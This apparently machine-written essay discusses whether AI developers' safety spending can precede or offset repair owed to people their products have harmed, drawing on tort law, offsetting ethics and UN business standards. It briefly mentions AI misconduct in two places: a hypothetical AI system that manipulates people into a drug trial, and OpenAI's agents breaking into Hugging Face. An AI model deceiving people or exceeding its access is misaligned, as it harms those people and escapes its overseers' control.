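Suppose a firm carelessly broke Ann's leg last year and will break Ben's tomorrow unless it spends $8,000 on a guard rail. Treating Ann would also cost $8,000, and the firm can afford only one. Suppose also that the reasons against breaking a person's leg have a total weight of 100. The guard rail satisfies all of them in Ben's case, while treatment satisfies perhaps 70 in Ann's, because it cannot undo the pain or give back the months she has lost. The firm should therefore protect Ben. The 70 is only a guess, but if repair satisfies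 the same reasons as prevention less completely, it cannot take priority over preventing an equal injury.

Ann might complain that the firm has already wronged her and wrongs her again by making her wait. She would be right, but if the firm breaks Ben's leg, he will have the same complaint and the firm will owe two repairs instead of one. A better objection is that the argument covers only comparable injuries, so it gives the firm no reason to save Ben from a bruise while Ann cannot walk. The argument also depends on the continuity thesis, which Fornaroli rejects. Even on Fornaroli's view, it would be odd to correct the neglect of one person by neglecting another.

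A company that wants safety testing to come before its victims' claims has to treat the testing as part of its duty not to harm, so it cannot also count the testing as a good deed. Similarly, nobody praises a driver for having working brakes, and a driver who had run someone over would not satisfy the victim by replacing hers. Spending on testing does help to discharge an obligation, contrary to what the repair-first claim implies, but that obligation is separate from the one the company has to the people it has injured.

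### Whether being at risk gives someone a claim

Critics can reply that Ann's broken leg is certain, whereas a catastrophe may never happen. Probability does affect how much a piece of safety work is worth. If there were only a 50% chance that the firm would break Ben's leg, the guard rail would score 50 against 70 for treatment, and Ann should come first. But probability doesn't settle which duty the work falls under. A driver whose brakes will probably last another month still replaces them for the sake of people she might otherwise hit.

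Critics might add that Ann has a claim now, while the people at risk will have one only if something happens to them. Philosophers discuss this as the problem of pure risk, meaning risk that never turns into harm. For example, most people think a drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone acted wrongly, but it is hard to explain why.

One explanation is that being at risk is itself a harm. Zhou (2024) says in *Undesirably risky affairs* that the dominant view rejects this, but argues that people can suffer harm from risks they do not want. In *What's Wrong with Risk?*, Parr and Slavny (2019) object to the ideas that pure risks are harms and that they are wrong because they impede people's autonomy, but still accept that imposing a pure risk is sometimes wrong.

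Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, connect the problem with domination, which is roughly being subject to someone else's unchecked power. One of their opening cases is from Chandler, Arizona, where residents slashed the tyres of Google's self-driving cars to protest against trials in their neighbourhood. If domination is the problem, a developer may wrong people by deciding alone how much danger they will face, and better testing would not entirely fix that.

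The "unificationism" that Maheshwari (2024) defends in *A unificationist approach to wrongful pure risking* best fits the brakes case. It holds that risking a harm is wrong for the same reason as doing it, even if the harm never happens. On this view, a developer's duty to make its models safer is the ordinary duty not to injure or kill people, applied when the developer does not know whether it will do so.

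Such a duty needs limits, because even a driver with new brakes imposes some risk. In *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, Endörfer (2025) starts with the small chance that brakes will fail while someone is driving to work, and asks what we owe to people severely harmed by risky activities that greatly benefit society. A developer could therefore be right to release a useful model and still owe something to the people it hurts.

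Smith lists signs that a risky act has infringed someone's right even though it did no harm. For example, no amount of pleasure could justify it, and a bystander may use force to prevent it. To explain why ordinary driving is different, *Probability, normalcy and the right against risk imposition* (2024) distinguishes the probability of a harm from how abnormal it would be. A brake failure in a well-maintained car needs explaining, but a loss at Russian roulette does not, even if the gun has a million chambers. A developer that understood its model well could say that a disaster would be like the brake failure. Weil thinks developers do not understand their most powerful systems, which would make releasing one more like Russian roulette.

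If imposing a risk on people can wrong them even if no harm follows, developers owe it to people alive today to prevent risks from their own systems, and critics cannot dismiss those people as merely possible victims. Ann's claim may still be stronger than that of any one person at risk, because she has already lost the use of a leg and most of the people at risk will lose nothing.

### Firms that could stop building

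A driver who owes $600 to a past victim and needs another $600 for new brakes has a third option, which is to pay the victim and leave the car at home.

A developer can do the same with a model it has not released. Suppose the whole 1.0% risk in the $100 million example comes from one such model. The programme averts 1,000 expected deaths and leaves 9,000. Cancelling the model averts all 10,000, and the firm can then pay its victims in full. It has to choose between its victims and its safety programme only because it intends to release the model. Critics can therefore accept that preventing new harm takes priority over repairing old harm and still deny that the firm has any excuse for paying late.

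Sometimes the firm does have to choose. A developer cannot recall a model that the public has already copied, so a programme to limit the damage may be the only protection left. Cancelling a model also deprives other people of its benefits. Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, emphasises benefits that developers do not capture for themselves, such as better tools for defending computers against attack. Such benefits may justify releasing a model that carries some risk, but the developer still needs good safeguards.

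Lawyers disagree about whether releasing a model can be negligent in itself. Weil points out that after a road accident, courts ask whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. His summary of his proposals, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, therefore concludes that current law does not treat the choice not to build a system as a reasonable precaution.

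Ramakrishnan disagrees, citing a 2014 case in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that a company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or ought to know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The companies said instead that they had taken reasonable precautions. This is some evidence that they do not expect a jury to excuse them for releasing something they could not control.

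Developers often answer that if they stopped, less careful rivals would take their place. Elon Musk gave a simpler version in remarks quoted by Friedman (2025) in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, saying he had been dragging his feet on AI until he realised that "it's happening whether I do it or not". That suggests only that stopping would make no difference, which on Barry and Øverland's view would reduce his responsibility without removing it.

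The argument about careless rivals is better, because it claims that the firm's presence reduces the total danger. Suppose the firm's model carries a 1.0% risk of killing a million people, but if the firm withdrew, a rival would fill the gap with a model that carries a 1.5% risk. By staying in the market, the firm averts

(1.5% − 1.0%) × 1,000,000 = 5,000 expected deaths

This benefits the world, and the firm may call its decision to compete beneficence. But its own model still has an expected toll of 10,000 deaths, and any work to reduce that number falls under its duty not to harm. Likewise, a sober man who drives a bus because the only other driver is drunk does the passengers a favour, but he still owes it to them to check the brakes.

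It is open to doubt whether a developer does others a favour by building risky AI that a less careful developer would otherwise build. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons and is offered a job developing them. If George refuses, a more zealous chemist will take the job. Williams did not think it obvious that George should accept, because he held that each of us is specially responsible for what we ourselves do.

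The forecast about rivals also deserves suspicion. Any developer can claim that its competitors are more careless, but these claims cannot all be true. Friedman describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm has an incentive to cut corners even if all of them would prefer to slow down. The argument for continuing fails if rivals would agree to stop too, so a firm that relies on it should try hard to get such an agreement.

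### Harms that nobody can repair afterwards

Irreparability strengthens the case for prevention, since after a large enough catastrophe there may be nobody left to compensate. Treatment satisfied 70% of the reasons against breaking Ann's leg, but repair would satisfy none of the reasons against causing human extinction. The abstract *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* (2018) proposes, as one version of a principle, that it is wrong to impose a risk of harm that is in principle irreparable. Taken literally, this would forbid driving, because driving risks killing people and nobody can repair a death.

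A smaller catastrophe might leave survivors and courts but cost more than the developer owns. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with assets of $5 billion that could cause $200 billion of damage. It can choose among three safety regimes, which reduce the chance of catastrophe from 2% to 1%, 0.5% or 0.1%. Under strict liability, the firm expects to lose its assets multiplied by the chance of catastrophe, plus whatever it spends on safety. The total for everyone includes the damage it could not pay for:

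| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected loss to the firm, including cost | Expected loss to everyone, including cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

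A firm that cared only about money would choose the basic regime, although the comprehensive one is far better for everyone taken together. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law gives better incentives in such cases, because a firm that takes more care is more likely to escape liability. On these figures the improvement is limited. If courts cleared every firm that had the advanced regime, the firm would buy it, since $50 million is less than $60 million. But it would not spend $200 million on the comprehensive regime, because it expects to lose only $100 million if it does nothing. Under strict liability, the comprehensive regime would become its cheapest choice only if it had more than $37.5 billion at stake.

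A developer's duty not to harm can therefore require safety spending even when the threat of a lawsuit would not make it profitable. Ramakrishnan thinks it plausible that when risks are gigantic, preventing harm far outweighs questions of justice between the parties to a lawsuit. That is a reason to put urgent prevention first, but it does not cancel what the developer owes to anyone it has already injured.

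Large debts for past harm could also increase future risk. Ramakrishnan warns that a developer facing ruin over one disaster would have little left to lose, so it might "gamble for resurrection" by taking new risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. Lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating dangers, since the results may become evidence against them. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability is not enough, and that independent parties need legal power to check developers' safety work before anyone gets hurt.

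### Making future harm payable in advance

Some legal scholars and campaigners want developers to bear more of the cost of a catastrophe before it happens, or at least to know that they will have to pay if it does. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), a central disagreement is whether companies should be strictly liable for harm their agents cause or liable only if they failed to take reasonable precautions.

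Weil proposes strict liability, with extra punitive damages after a near miss. He imagines an AI system that cannot honestly recruit enough people for a drug trial, so it manipulates them into joining, and some suffer terrible side effects. The company would compensate them and also pay for the risk that a system willing to deceive people could have done something much worse. Since nobody can sue after human extinction, Weil argues, courts should make companies pay for that risk when a smaller accident reveals it.

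This works only if near misses are common. In simplified form, if a catastrophe would cost *H* and there are *N* near misses for each catastrophe, the extra charge for each near miss is

*H* / *N*

If a catastrophe would cause $200 billion in harm and there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, the charge for each near miss is $200 million. With only 10 near misses, it is $20 billion, more than Ramakrishnan's $5 billion firm could pay. That firm could pay the full charge only if there were at least 40 near misses for every catastrophe. Weil accepts this limit and says governments may need to approve models before release if near misses turn out to be rare.

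It is not obvious who should receive the extra money. The people hurt in the drug trial deserve compensation for their injuries, but they have no special claim to payment for a disaster that threatened everyone. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil discusses putting part of the extra money into an AI safety fund. This would keep the charge for endangering the public separate from the repair owed to the injured, so the company could not use one to reduce the other.

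Weil also suggests requiring developers to carry more insurance the more dangerous a system's capabilities are, so that a developer would have to persuade an insurer to cover a model before training or releasing it. He thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to adopt his plan for punitive damages. Courts currently award such damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and have no precedent for basing them on harm that did not occur.

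Friedman's proposal, shared residual liability, would make rival developers pay whatever the responsible firm could not. If the $5 billion firm caused the $200 billion catastrophe, its rivals would owe the other $195 billion, divided according to how risky each one was. A rival with a fifth of the total would owe $39 billion. Moving the firm from the basic to the comprehensive regime costs $190 million and cuts the chance of catastrophe by 0.9 percentage points, which is worth

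0.9% × $39 billion = $351 million

to that rival alone. It would save money by paying for the whole improvement itself.

Under such a law, helping a competitor become safer would no longer be just charity, because every developer would be held responsible for its competitors' disasters. Whether that is fair depends on how the law measures riskiness. Friedman suggests a formula based on factors such as computing power, the size of a firm's models and its AI revenue. These mostly measure size, so a large, careful developer could owe more than a small, reckless one.

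The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a model bill for American states that would make the largest developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. The bill defines catastrophic harm as at least 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries or illnesses, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. All developers that materially contributed to the AI model would be jointly and severally liable, and they could not use contracts to pass the cost on to their customers.

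Tsalidis (2026) justifies the bill in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* by saying that a single failure could do more damage than any "victim, deployer, or insurer can absorb". If an insurer cannot absorb the loss, many developers probably cannot either, yet the bill would not require them to buy insurance or keep money in reserve. Victims of the worst catastrophes could win in court and still receive only a fraction of their losses.

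The bill might do more for victims of smaller disasters, including some that resemble the harms critics already complain about. The 100 deaths can accumulate over twelve months from a single developer's models, so a company whose chatbots caused 100 separate suicides in a year could be strictly liable for a catastrophe. As in the example of the 14 deaths, a family could still have trouble proving that its relative was one of the 100.

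## Whether helping others can stand in for repair

Suppose a court finds that a developer's chatbot caused a teenager's suicide. The developer pays the family nothing, but gives $10 million to a programme that protects everyone from engineered viruses. The fourth premise of the repair-first argument is that nobody can fulfil a duty to one person by helping others. If that premise is true, the developer owes the family as much as it did before the gift.

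Offsetting is trying to cancel the wrongness of a harm by providing an equal or greater benefit, often to other people. Most philosophical work on it is about greenhouse gases, because many people already pay to offset their flights.

### Three kinds of offsetting

Chappell's *Three kinds of offsetting* (2018) distinguishes three practices that are often grouped under the same word. Preventative offsetting stops one's own harm from happening. If only the total greenhouse gas matters, someone who emits a tonne and pays others to emit a tonne less leaves the total unchanged. In cause-specific offsetting, a person causes one harm and prevents a similar harm elsewhere. Cause-neutral offsetting makes up for a harm with unrelated good, as when someone pollutes a river and gives to a poverty charity.

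| Kind | A polluter's version | A developer's version |
|---|---|---|
| Preventative | Cancelling out one's own emissions | Adding a safeguard before a new model can hurt anyone |
| Cause-specific | Polluting one river and cleaning another | Funding suicide prevention after a chatbot contributed to a death |
| Cause-neutral | Polluting a river and giving to a poverty charity | Funding defences against engineered viruses after the same death |

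Preventative offsetting has to work before the harm occurs, so it cannot help someone who is already injured. When a developer counts its work on catastrophic risk as an offset for a labeller's trauma or a wrongful death, the offset is nearly always cause-neutral.

Chappell thinks people can offset diffuse harms, such as everyday pollution, and sees no clear moral reason to do so through a related cause rather than an unrelated one. He thinks it is enough for most people to do more good than harm over a lifetime. But he denies that anyone can offset a specific wrong or a violation of someone's rights. Murder violates a neighbour's rights in a way that breathing out carbon dioxide does not.

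On this view, a developer could offset its data centres' carbon emissions by buying malaria nets. It might also be able to offset some of what Bender called pollution of the information ecosystem. But it could not offset a death or the trauma of a worker it had wronged. Even a philosopher who welcomes offsetting therefore accepts the fourth premise for the injuries that lead to lawsuits.

A commenter on Chappell's post doubted that the line is so clear. If a factory dumps mercury in a river, nobody knows who will fall ill, but the people who do fall ill seem to have a complaint. Users hurt by a faulty chatbot are in a similar position, even if nobody can identify them, as in the example of the 14 deaths. Chappell's rule works better if "diffuse" covers harms spread thinly over many people and excludes serious harms to a few people whom nobody has yet identified.

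### Carbon offsets and the people they miss

Over a lifetime, an average American emits about 1,200 tonnes of greenhouse gas. The cheapest good offsets for that amount cost about $6,000 and save somewhere between six months and seven years of life in total, spread over billions of people. A malaria charity can save a child's life for $3,000 to $5,000, and a child saved gains about 57 years. Even at the higher price, $6,000 given to the charity would save

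($6,000 / $5,000) × 57 ≈ 68 years of life

This is roughly ten times the highest estimate for the offsets. The philosopher John Broome knew that offsetting was an inefficient way to do good, but in *Climate Matters* (2012) he told readers not to send the money to a better charity. Someone who did so would do more good but act unjustly, because her emissions would still harm people. If she offset them, Broome thought, they would harm nobody.

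Stefánsson, in *Should I offset or should I do more good?*, replies that offsets do not help the people whom the emissions put at risk. Weather is so sensitive to small changes that a Sunday drive might help cause a storm in one place while the trees planted to offset the drive prevent a drought somewhere else, which does nothing for the people in the storm's path. Stefánsson compares this to breaking Abel's window and then mending Beatrice's bike, which does not make up for the window. Mending Abel's car would not either, unless he asks for that instead. Since offsetting does not give the victims what the emitter owes them, Stefánsson treats it as just one way of doing good, and concludes that there is stronger reason to give to the malaria charity.

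Stefánsson reaches this conclusion, which seems to favour spending money wherever it does the most good, only because offsets cannot compensate the victims of a particular drive. He accepts that the reason to offset would be much stronger if the money reached them. A developer facing a lawsuit knows who is asking for compensation. If it has wronged them, funding virus research instead is like mending Beatrice's bike, and Stefánsson's reasoning favours paying them.

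In *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, Barry and Cullity defend offsetting as a way to avoid imposing risk. They ask us to imagine a lottery in which the person whose number is drawn from a bag will be harmed. Someone who shakes the bag just before the draw probably changes who suffers, but makes nobody's chances worse. They think a person who emits greenhouse gases and offsets them can be in the same position.

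One proposed condition for offsetting a risk is that nobody's prospects get worse, judging by the evidence the person should have had when she acted. Meg takes a motorboat on a river and runs a machine that removes as much toxin as her boat adds, so the people downstream are in no more danger than before. Greg boats on the same river but runs his machine on another one. He makes the town on the other river safer but puts the town downstream of his boat in more danger, and it is hard to see how he could justify this to the people he endangered.

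Timing also matters, because people usually emit first and offset later. Barry and Cullity estimate that if the effects of offsetting lag by a year on average, a lifetime of emissions shortens other people's lives by about four hours in total, instead of six months. They compare this with the small risks we already accept from driving.

A developer could meet Barry and Cullity's condition if it removed as much risk as it added, for the same people and at about the same time. A developer that endangers teenagers with a chatbot and protects the general public from viruses is more like Greg. Barry and Cullity add that someone who could remove a serious risk cannot justify leaving it in place by spending the money on a greater good for others. Their condition concerns risk, and once someone has been harmed, lowering everyone's future risk does not compensate that person.

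### Safety work a developer already owes

A further condition on offsetting is that the action must not already be owed to the people at risk. Barry and Cullity set this out in an earlier article, which Berkey discusses in *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?*. Suppose the people downstream pay a man to remove 100 units of toxin from their river. He does so, then goes boating and puts 100 units back. He cannot count the removal as an offset for his trip, because he already owed it to them.

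For the same reason, a developer cannot use safety tests that it already owes to offset some other danger it creates.

Work that makes rivals safer is harder to classify. Barry and Cullity deny that a boater can offset his own trip by paying his neighbour Ned to cancel one. Berkey thinks this is too strict. Suppose the river already contains 1,000 units of toxin, the boater and Ned would each add 100 by boating, and the boater has $100 to spend. If he spends it all on removing 100 units and Ned goes boating, the river will contain 1,100 units. If he pays Ned $50 to stay at home and spends the other $50 on removing 50 units, it will contain 1,050. Berkey finds it implausible that only the first plan is permissible, since the second leaves the town safer for the same money.

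He proposes instead that the boater must spend at least what it would cost to remove all of his own toxin, in whatever way best protects the people downstream. If no machine can remove the toxin, the boater must not go at all, even if he has persuaded Ned to stay at home. By the same reasoning, a developer that does not know how to make its own model safe cannot earn the right to release it by paying a reckless rival to cancel a similar one.

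### Jennifer and the wealthy neighbourhood

Berkey argues in *Offsetting Risks to the Unjustly Advantaged* that the people someone has wronged sometimes should not come first, even when money can reach them. In the paper's example, Jennifer's car gives off a mildly carcinogenic gas that travels no more than a quarter of a mile. She enjoys aimless drives and takes a route through a wealthy neighbourhood, where a few dozen houses are close enough to be affected. Her five drives in the past year raised each resident's risk of cancer by about 0.01 per cent. She wronged the residents because she had no good reason to expose them to this risk.

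For $1,000 she could remove as much gas from the neighbourhood as she released. She could instead remove the same amount from a much poorer neighbourhood where people breathe in more of it, or give the $1,000 to a malaria charity. If 100 people live near her route, her drives cause

100 × 0.01% = 0.01 expected cancers

At $5,000 a life, the charity would save 0.2 expected lives, which is 20 times as many, and not every cancer is fatal.

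Berkey thinks Jennifer has stronger reason to spend the money elsewhere. The residents live longer and have more money and free time than most people, including advantages they would not have in a just society. They remain unjustly advantaged even after Jennifer's drives, which Berkey thinks weakens their claim to her limited resources. He thinks they could not reasonably complain if she instead cleaned the air of a poor community with 25 times their cancer rate.

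If Berkey is right, repair does not always come first, even when the wrongdoer can reach the victims. But this does not refute the fourth premise, because Berkey says that the reasons to compensate the residents can be outweighed, not that Jennifer satisfies them by helping somebody else. He thinks she plausibly still owes the residents an apology, which fits the no-credit reading.

Among people with complaints against AI developers, a rich novelist whose books a company copied without permission is probably the most like Jennifer's residents. Low-paid data workers are in nearly the opposite position. If an unjust advantage weakens a person's claim, an unjust disadvantage should strengthen it. A developer that had traumatised such workers would have both of Berkey's reasons to help them, because it had wronged them and they already had less than their fair share.

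Berkey's reasoning is harder to apply to bereaved families. It might weaken a Californian family's claim to a large payment, since that family may be far richer than one threatened by malaria. But Jennifer's residents each faced a tiny extra risk and went on living unusually good lives, whereas few people would say that parents who have lost a child remain advantaged "all things considered", whatever their income.

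Work on catastrophic risk also fits Berkey's argument less well than malaria nets do, because it protects rich and poor alike and so does not particularly help people who have less than their fair share. Its main advantage is the amount of good it might do, which is much harder to estimate than the effect of a malaria net. Jennifer has only $1,000 to direct, whereas a large developer can often afford both repair and risk work. Letting a company decide that the people it has injured are too well off to need its money is also clearly risky, and Cordelli's remark that debtors cannot be choosers applies here too.

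### Whether a small wrong can be offset

A developer might accept that it cannot offset a death but hope to offset lesser wrongs. In *The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting*, John, Askell and Wilkinson argue that this view leads to a dilemma. They imagine Marvin, who burns down a house with a family of six inside because he enjoys arson, then gives enough money to fire safety in poor countries to prevent at least as many deaths. Marvin clearly acts wrongly. They compare him with Nikita, who flies to Thailand on holiday and pays for trees to absorb the carbon. Like Stefánsson, they think the trees help different people from those the flight harms, so her offset works the same way as Marvin's.

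To see the dilemma, suppose a donation to strangers can offset some very small wrong, such as deliberately overcharging a user by $1. It seems that a slightly larger donation should be able to offset a slightly worse wrong, such as overcharging her by $2. Suppose also that wrongs range from trivial to terrible with no large gaps, and that if one wrong is at least as serious as a second, and the second at least as serious as a third, then the first is at least as serious as the third. After enough small steps, we reach Marvin's arson and conclude that a large enough donation can offset that too.

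To avoid this conclusion, a defender of offsetting has to draw a sharp line between wrongs that can be offset and wrongs that can't. Perhaps donating $10,000 to a workplace safety group can offset breaking a colleague's arm, but no sum can offset breaking it very slightly more brutally. John and colleagues find such a line implausible. They prefer to reject the first step and say that nobody can make a wrong act permissible by helping people other than its victims.

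The argument resembles an ancient puzzle about heaps. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, yet if we remove enough grains, no heap is left. Most people still believe in heaps and conclude that "heap" has a blurred boundary. A defender of offsetting could likewise say that the boundary between wrongs we can and can't offset is blurred. This seems to me a good reply, but it would not help a developer much, because a death or severe trauma is far beyond any plausible boundary.

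Another reply is that some wrongs differ in kind, as Chappell's distinction between diffuse harms and violations of rights suggests. John and colleagues answer that differences in risk create a series of intermediate cases between kinds. Murder may be much worse than causing a paper cut, but between them are acts with a 1% chance of being murder, a 2% chance, and so on. Anyone who draws a sharp line must say that a tiny increase in the chance makes the act much worse.

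Their conclusion is about whether an offset can make an act permissible, not whether it can settle what someone owes afterwards. In another of their examples, Hiroki drops a brick on Gemma's foot. Paying her hospital bills would not justify dropping the brick, but he may commit a further wrong if he does not pay. If he instead gives the money to a charity that protects bricklayers' feet, he has neither justified what he did nor compensated Gemma.

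They do find one reason to prefer the bricklayers' charity to an unrelated one. People who have caused a particular kind of harm should show that they oppose it, partly to discourage complacency in others. A developer whose chatbot contributed to a suicide therefore has a reason to fund suicide prevention that does not apply to defences against viruses, though neither gift would compensate the family.

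### Blame, motives and a limited budget

Good deeds may still change how we should judge the wrongdoer. In *Moral Offsetting*, Foerster separates offsetting the wrongness of an act from offsetting the blame for it. His example is Jeff, who eats meat and gives an extra $200 a year to animal charities to make up for it. If the gift offsets the wrongness, Jeff does nothing wrong by eating meat. If it offsets only the blame, eating meat is still wrong, but Jeff is no worse a person than if he had neither eaten meat nor donated.

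Foerster finds that moral theories disagree about whether Jeff's plan is wrong. A theory that requires people to do enough good over a lifetime could allow it. Kant's ethics probably could not, because someone who treats one person well has still treated another merely as a means.

Foerster thinks good deeds can offset blame whichever theory is right, but only if the motives are right. Someone who gives only to improve his own moral record earns no praise to offset the blame, while someone who also cares about the people or animals he helps earns some. By this standard, executives who sincerely fear extinction deserve more credit for their safety work than executives who want good publicity. But a grieving family might agree that a company's leaders are decent people and still expect the company to pay.

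Foerster holds that a good deed offsets a bad one only if the person could have done the good deed without the bad one. If the only way to rescue five people is to step on someone's foot, the rescue does not offset the sore foot. A developer might say it is like this rescuer because it can afford safety research only by selling chatbots. If so, the research might help justify selling them despite some unavoidable risk, but it would not justify injuries the developer could have avoided while still selling them, such as those caused by a missing age check. Even a justified rescuer might owe the injured person something, as the shipowner in the Minnesota case owed the dock owner.

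Foerster also describes "moral triaging" for people who expect to give up before doing everything they ought to. He advises them to begin with the duties that achieve the most for the least effort. If one duty is slightly more important than each of two others but would use up all of someone's willpower, she should do the other two first. A developer could cite this as a reason to begin with safety work that achieves a lot for little effort. But Foerster says triage does not excuse anyone from the duties lower on the list. Triage is also an awkward defence for a profitable company, which would have to say that it is unwilling to do everything it should.

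### When prevention is part of repair

Some theories of repair allow, or even require, work that prevents future harm. Psarras thinks the continuity thesis has the advantage of rejecting a sharp division between making up for the past and improving the future. But Psarras also quotes a formulation in which the new duty is "towards the same person", and on that formulation the father who missed the trip to the beach could not make up for it by taking the neighbours' children.

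In *The Ends of Harm* (2011), Victor Tadros argued that wrongdoers who cannot undo what they did may owe their victims protection from future harm. He used this idea to justify punishment, since punishing an offender can deter other people who might attack the victim. If an AI product causes a child's death, its developer cannot undo the death, but it could protect the parents' other children from the same product. On Tadros's argument, the developer may owe the parents this protection in addition to what it owes every user.

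John and colleagues report another argument by Tadros, for an exception to the fourth premise. Suppose one developer has injured a worker in Kenya and another has injured a worker in the Philippines, and each could treat the other's victim more cheaply. Tadros thinks they can be required to swap duties, so that each fulfils its duty by helping someone it had not injured. The swap works because both workers still get compensation, whereas if a developer funds virus research instead, nobody treats its victim.

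The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò goes further in connecting repair with the future. His "constructive" view treats reparations for slavery and colonialism as a project of building a just world. In an interview with the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, he contrasts it with views that aim to repair the original harm or to reconcile the people involved. The past still matters in his view, because the places that inherited the liabilities of past injustice should pay the most. The abstract of a Harvard University talk, *"Reconsidering Reparations" with Olufemi Taiwo*, puts climate change and distributive justice at the centre of the project.

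Táíwò developed his view of reparation for injustices that lasted for centuries and shaped the whole world, where most of the original victims and wrongdoers are dead. A developer might argue that making AI safe for everyone is reparation in this sense, but a data worker injured last year is alive and can say what she needs. Táíwò's proposals also include direct payments. In Dissent's *How to Repair the Planet*, he asks for "checks and sea walls and community control". Safety research might be like the sea walls, but a developer that chose the research on its own and paid nobody would have left out the payments and the community control.

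A typology of responses to AI harm also includes prevention. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, illustrate it with a hypothetical hospital. An update to transcription software makes it worse at understanding some doctors' accents. The errors enter patients' records, and a second company's program then underestimates some patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors respond too slowly. The four responses might look like this:

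| Response | Meaning | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Recourse | Stopping the harm | The hospital switches off the faulty program |
| Repair | Correcting the harm, so as to return the person to her earlier state | Doctors treat the patient, or the company corrects the software |
| Reparation | Compensating for the harm | Someone pays for the patient's pain and lost income |
| Prevention | Reducing a harm before it occurs | The companies test later updates for the same fault |

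Hopkins and colleagues say that an ideal response would include all four, so a company cannot use their list to justify choosing prevention and skipping the rest. The prevention in their example is also closely connected with the original harm, because the companies learn from this failure to avoid similar ones. Research on engineered viruses, by contrast, would not help the patients or improve the software.

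Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor (2026), in *Can Data Work be Reparative?*, examine an attempt by Tattle, an Indian civic technology organisation, to involve people affected by online abuse in preventing it. Tattle builds datasets for detecting abuse and testing the safety of language models. One is a list of more than 650 slurs in Hindi, Tamil, Malayalam and Indian English. For another, 23 contributors, including social workers, journalists and psychologists, helped to write 2,000 Hindi prompts about hate and sex-related crimes. Many of the contributors belonged to marginalised communities or worked closely with them.

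Chandhiramowuli and colleagues conclude that such datasets may make future harm less likely but do not repair past harm. They think the underlying wrong is the lack of accountability that allowed companies to neglect these communities. Following the philosopher Margaret Walker, they think amends require those responsible to acknowledge the wrong and accept that they owe the victims repair. On this view, people who have been harmed need the power to hold a company to account, which contributing to its data does not give them.

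This is mainly a philosophical conclusion, since a study of one organisation could not measure whether better datasets repair anything. But the 12 interviews are useful evidence of what contributors wanted. Most were willing to let large platforms use the slur list, even without payment, if it would help women and queer and trans people. One called this unfair but said refusing to deal with the platforms was "not an option". Tattle's research lead recalled that some journalists had faced physical violence and did not consider online abuse their biggest problem, and that one had asked why Tattle was trying to solve it at all.

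A company that assumes its victims want safer products may therefore be wrong, and it should ask them. If they ask for prevention, it can become part of repair, just as Abel can choose to have his car mended instead of his window. Suppose a developer owes a family $1 million, and the family agrees to accept $600,000 if the developer also builds a safeguard for teenagers. The safeguard reduces the debt by $400,000, the amount the family gave up for it, even if it costs $5 million to build. Without the family's agreement, the developer would still owe the full $1 million.

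Prevention can also be part of repair if it specifically benefits the injured people, as when a developer protects a surviving user from a relapse. A general reduction in risk is weaker evidence of repair, because the injured people gain no more from it than anyone else.

The case for counting help to others as repair is stronger when that help stops the same harm from happening again. Human rights standards call a commitment of this kind a guarantee of non-repetition. A developer may already owe the safeguard to its future users, but the same safeguard can also fulfil a duty to the people already harmed. Fixing the fault that killed a teenager protects other users and shows the family that the company takes the death seriously, but it does not replace the money the company owes them.

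Some work on catastrophic risk could count as repair. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company had a particular interest in better containment. If it asked OpenAI to work on containment, that could be part of the repair, along with payment for any damage. A data labeller who needs therapy has no particular interest in containment research, so OpenAI could not offer her that in place of treatment.

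## How human rights standards and debt law set the order

Philosophers disagree about what a company should do first when it has already harmed some people and may harm others, but governments and courts have had to answer the question in practice. Human rights standards for business set out how companies should rank past and future harms, and bankruptcy law deals with people who gave away money they owed to someone else. Nobody designed either for AI catastrophes, but both bear on whether safety spending can count towards what a developer owes.

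### What the UN expects of companies

In June 2011 the UN Human Rights Council endorsed the *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (Ruggie 2011), which the Harvard professor John Ruggie had written after six years of research and consultation. An earlier UN proposal would have placed governments' human rights duties directly on companies, but few governments supported it. By contrast, Ruggie wrote that his principles work out what existing standards imply and create no new obligations in international law. An injured person therefore cannot sue a developer merely for ignoring them. The principles are still good evidence of what governments and businesses accept, and Google and Meta have both publicly committed to them.

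Under Principles 17 and 19 of the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a company should prevent or reduce potential harms to people's rights and remedy actual harms, meaning those that have already occurred. Both tasks are part of a single responsibility to respect human rights. A developer that tests its own model for dangerous flaws is therefore meeting a responsibility that every company has, rather than doing something extra.

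According to the commentary on Principle 11, companies may support human rights in other ways, such as through charity, but this does not "offset a failure to respect human rights" in their own operations. *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), an official United Nations guide to the principles, also says that companies cannot offset violations of people's rights as they might offset carbon emissions.

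This is almost the no-credit reading, which holds that doing good elsewhere never reduces what a developer owes the people it injured. The guide gives no argument for this position, so it will not persuade someone who thinks enough good can cancel a wrong. But a company that has committed to the Guiding Principles has already accepted it.

### Who has to provide a remedy

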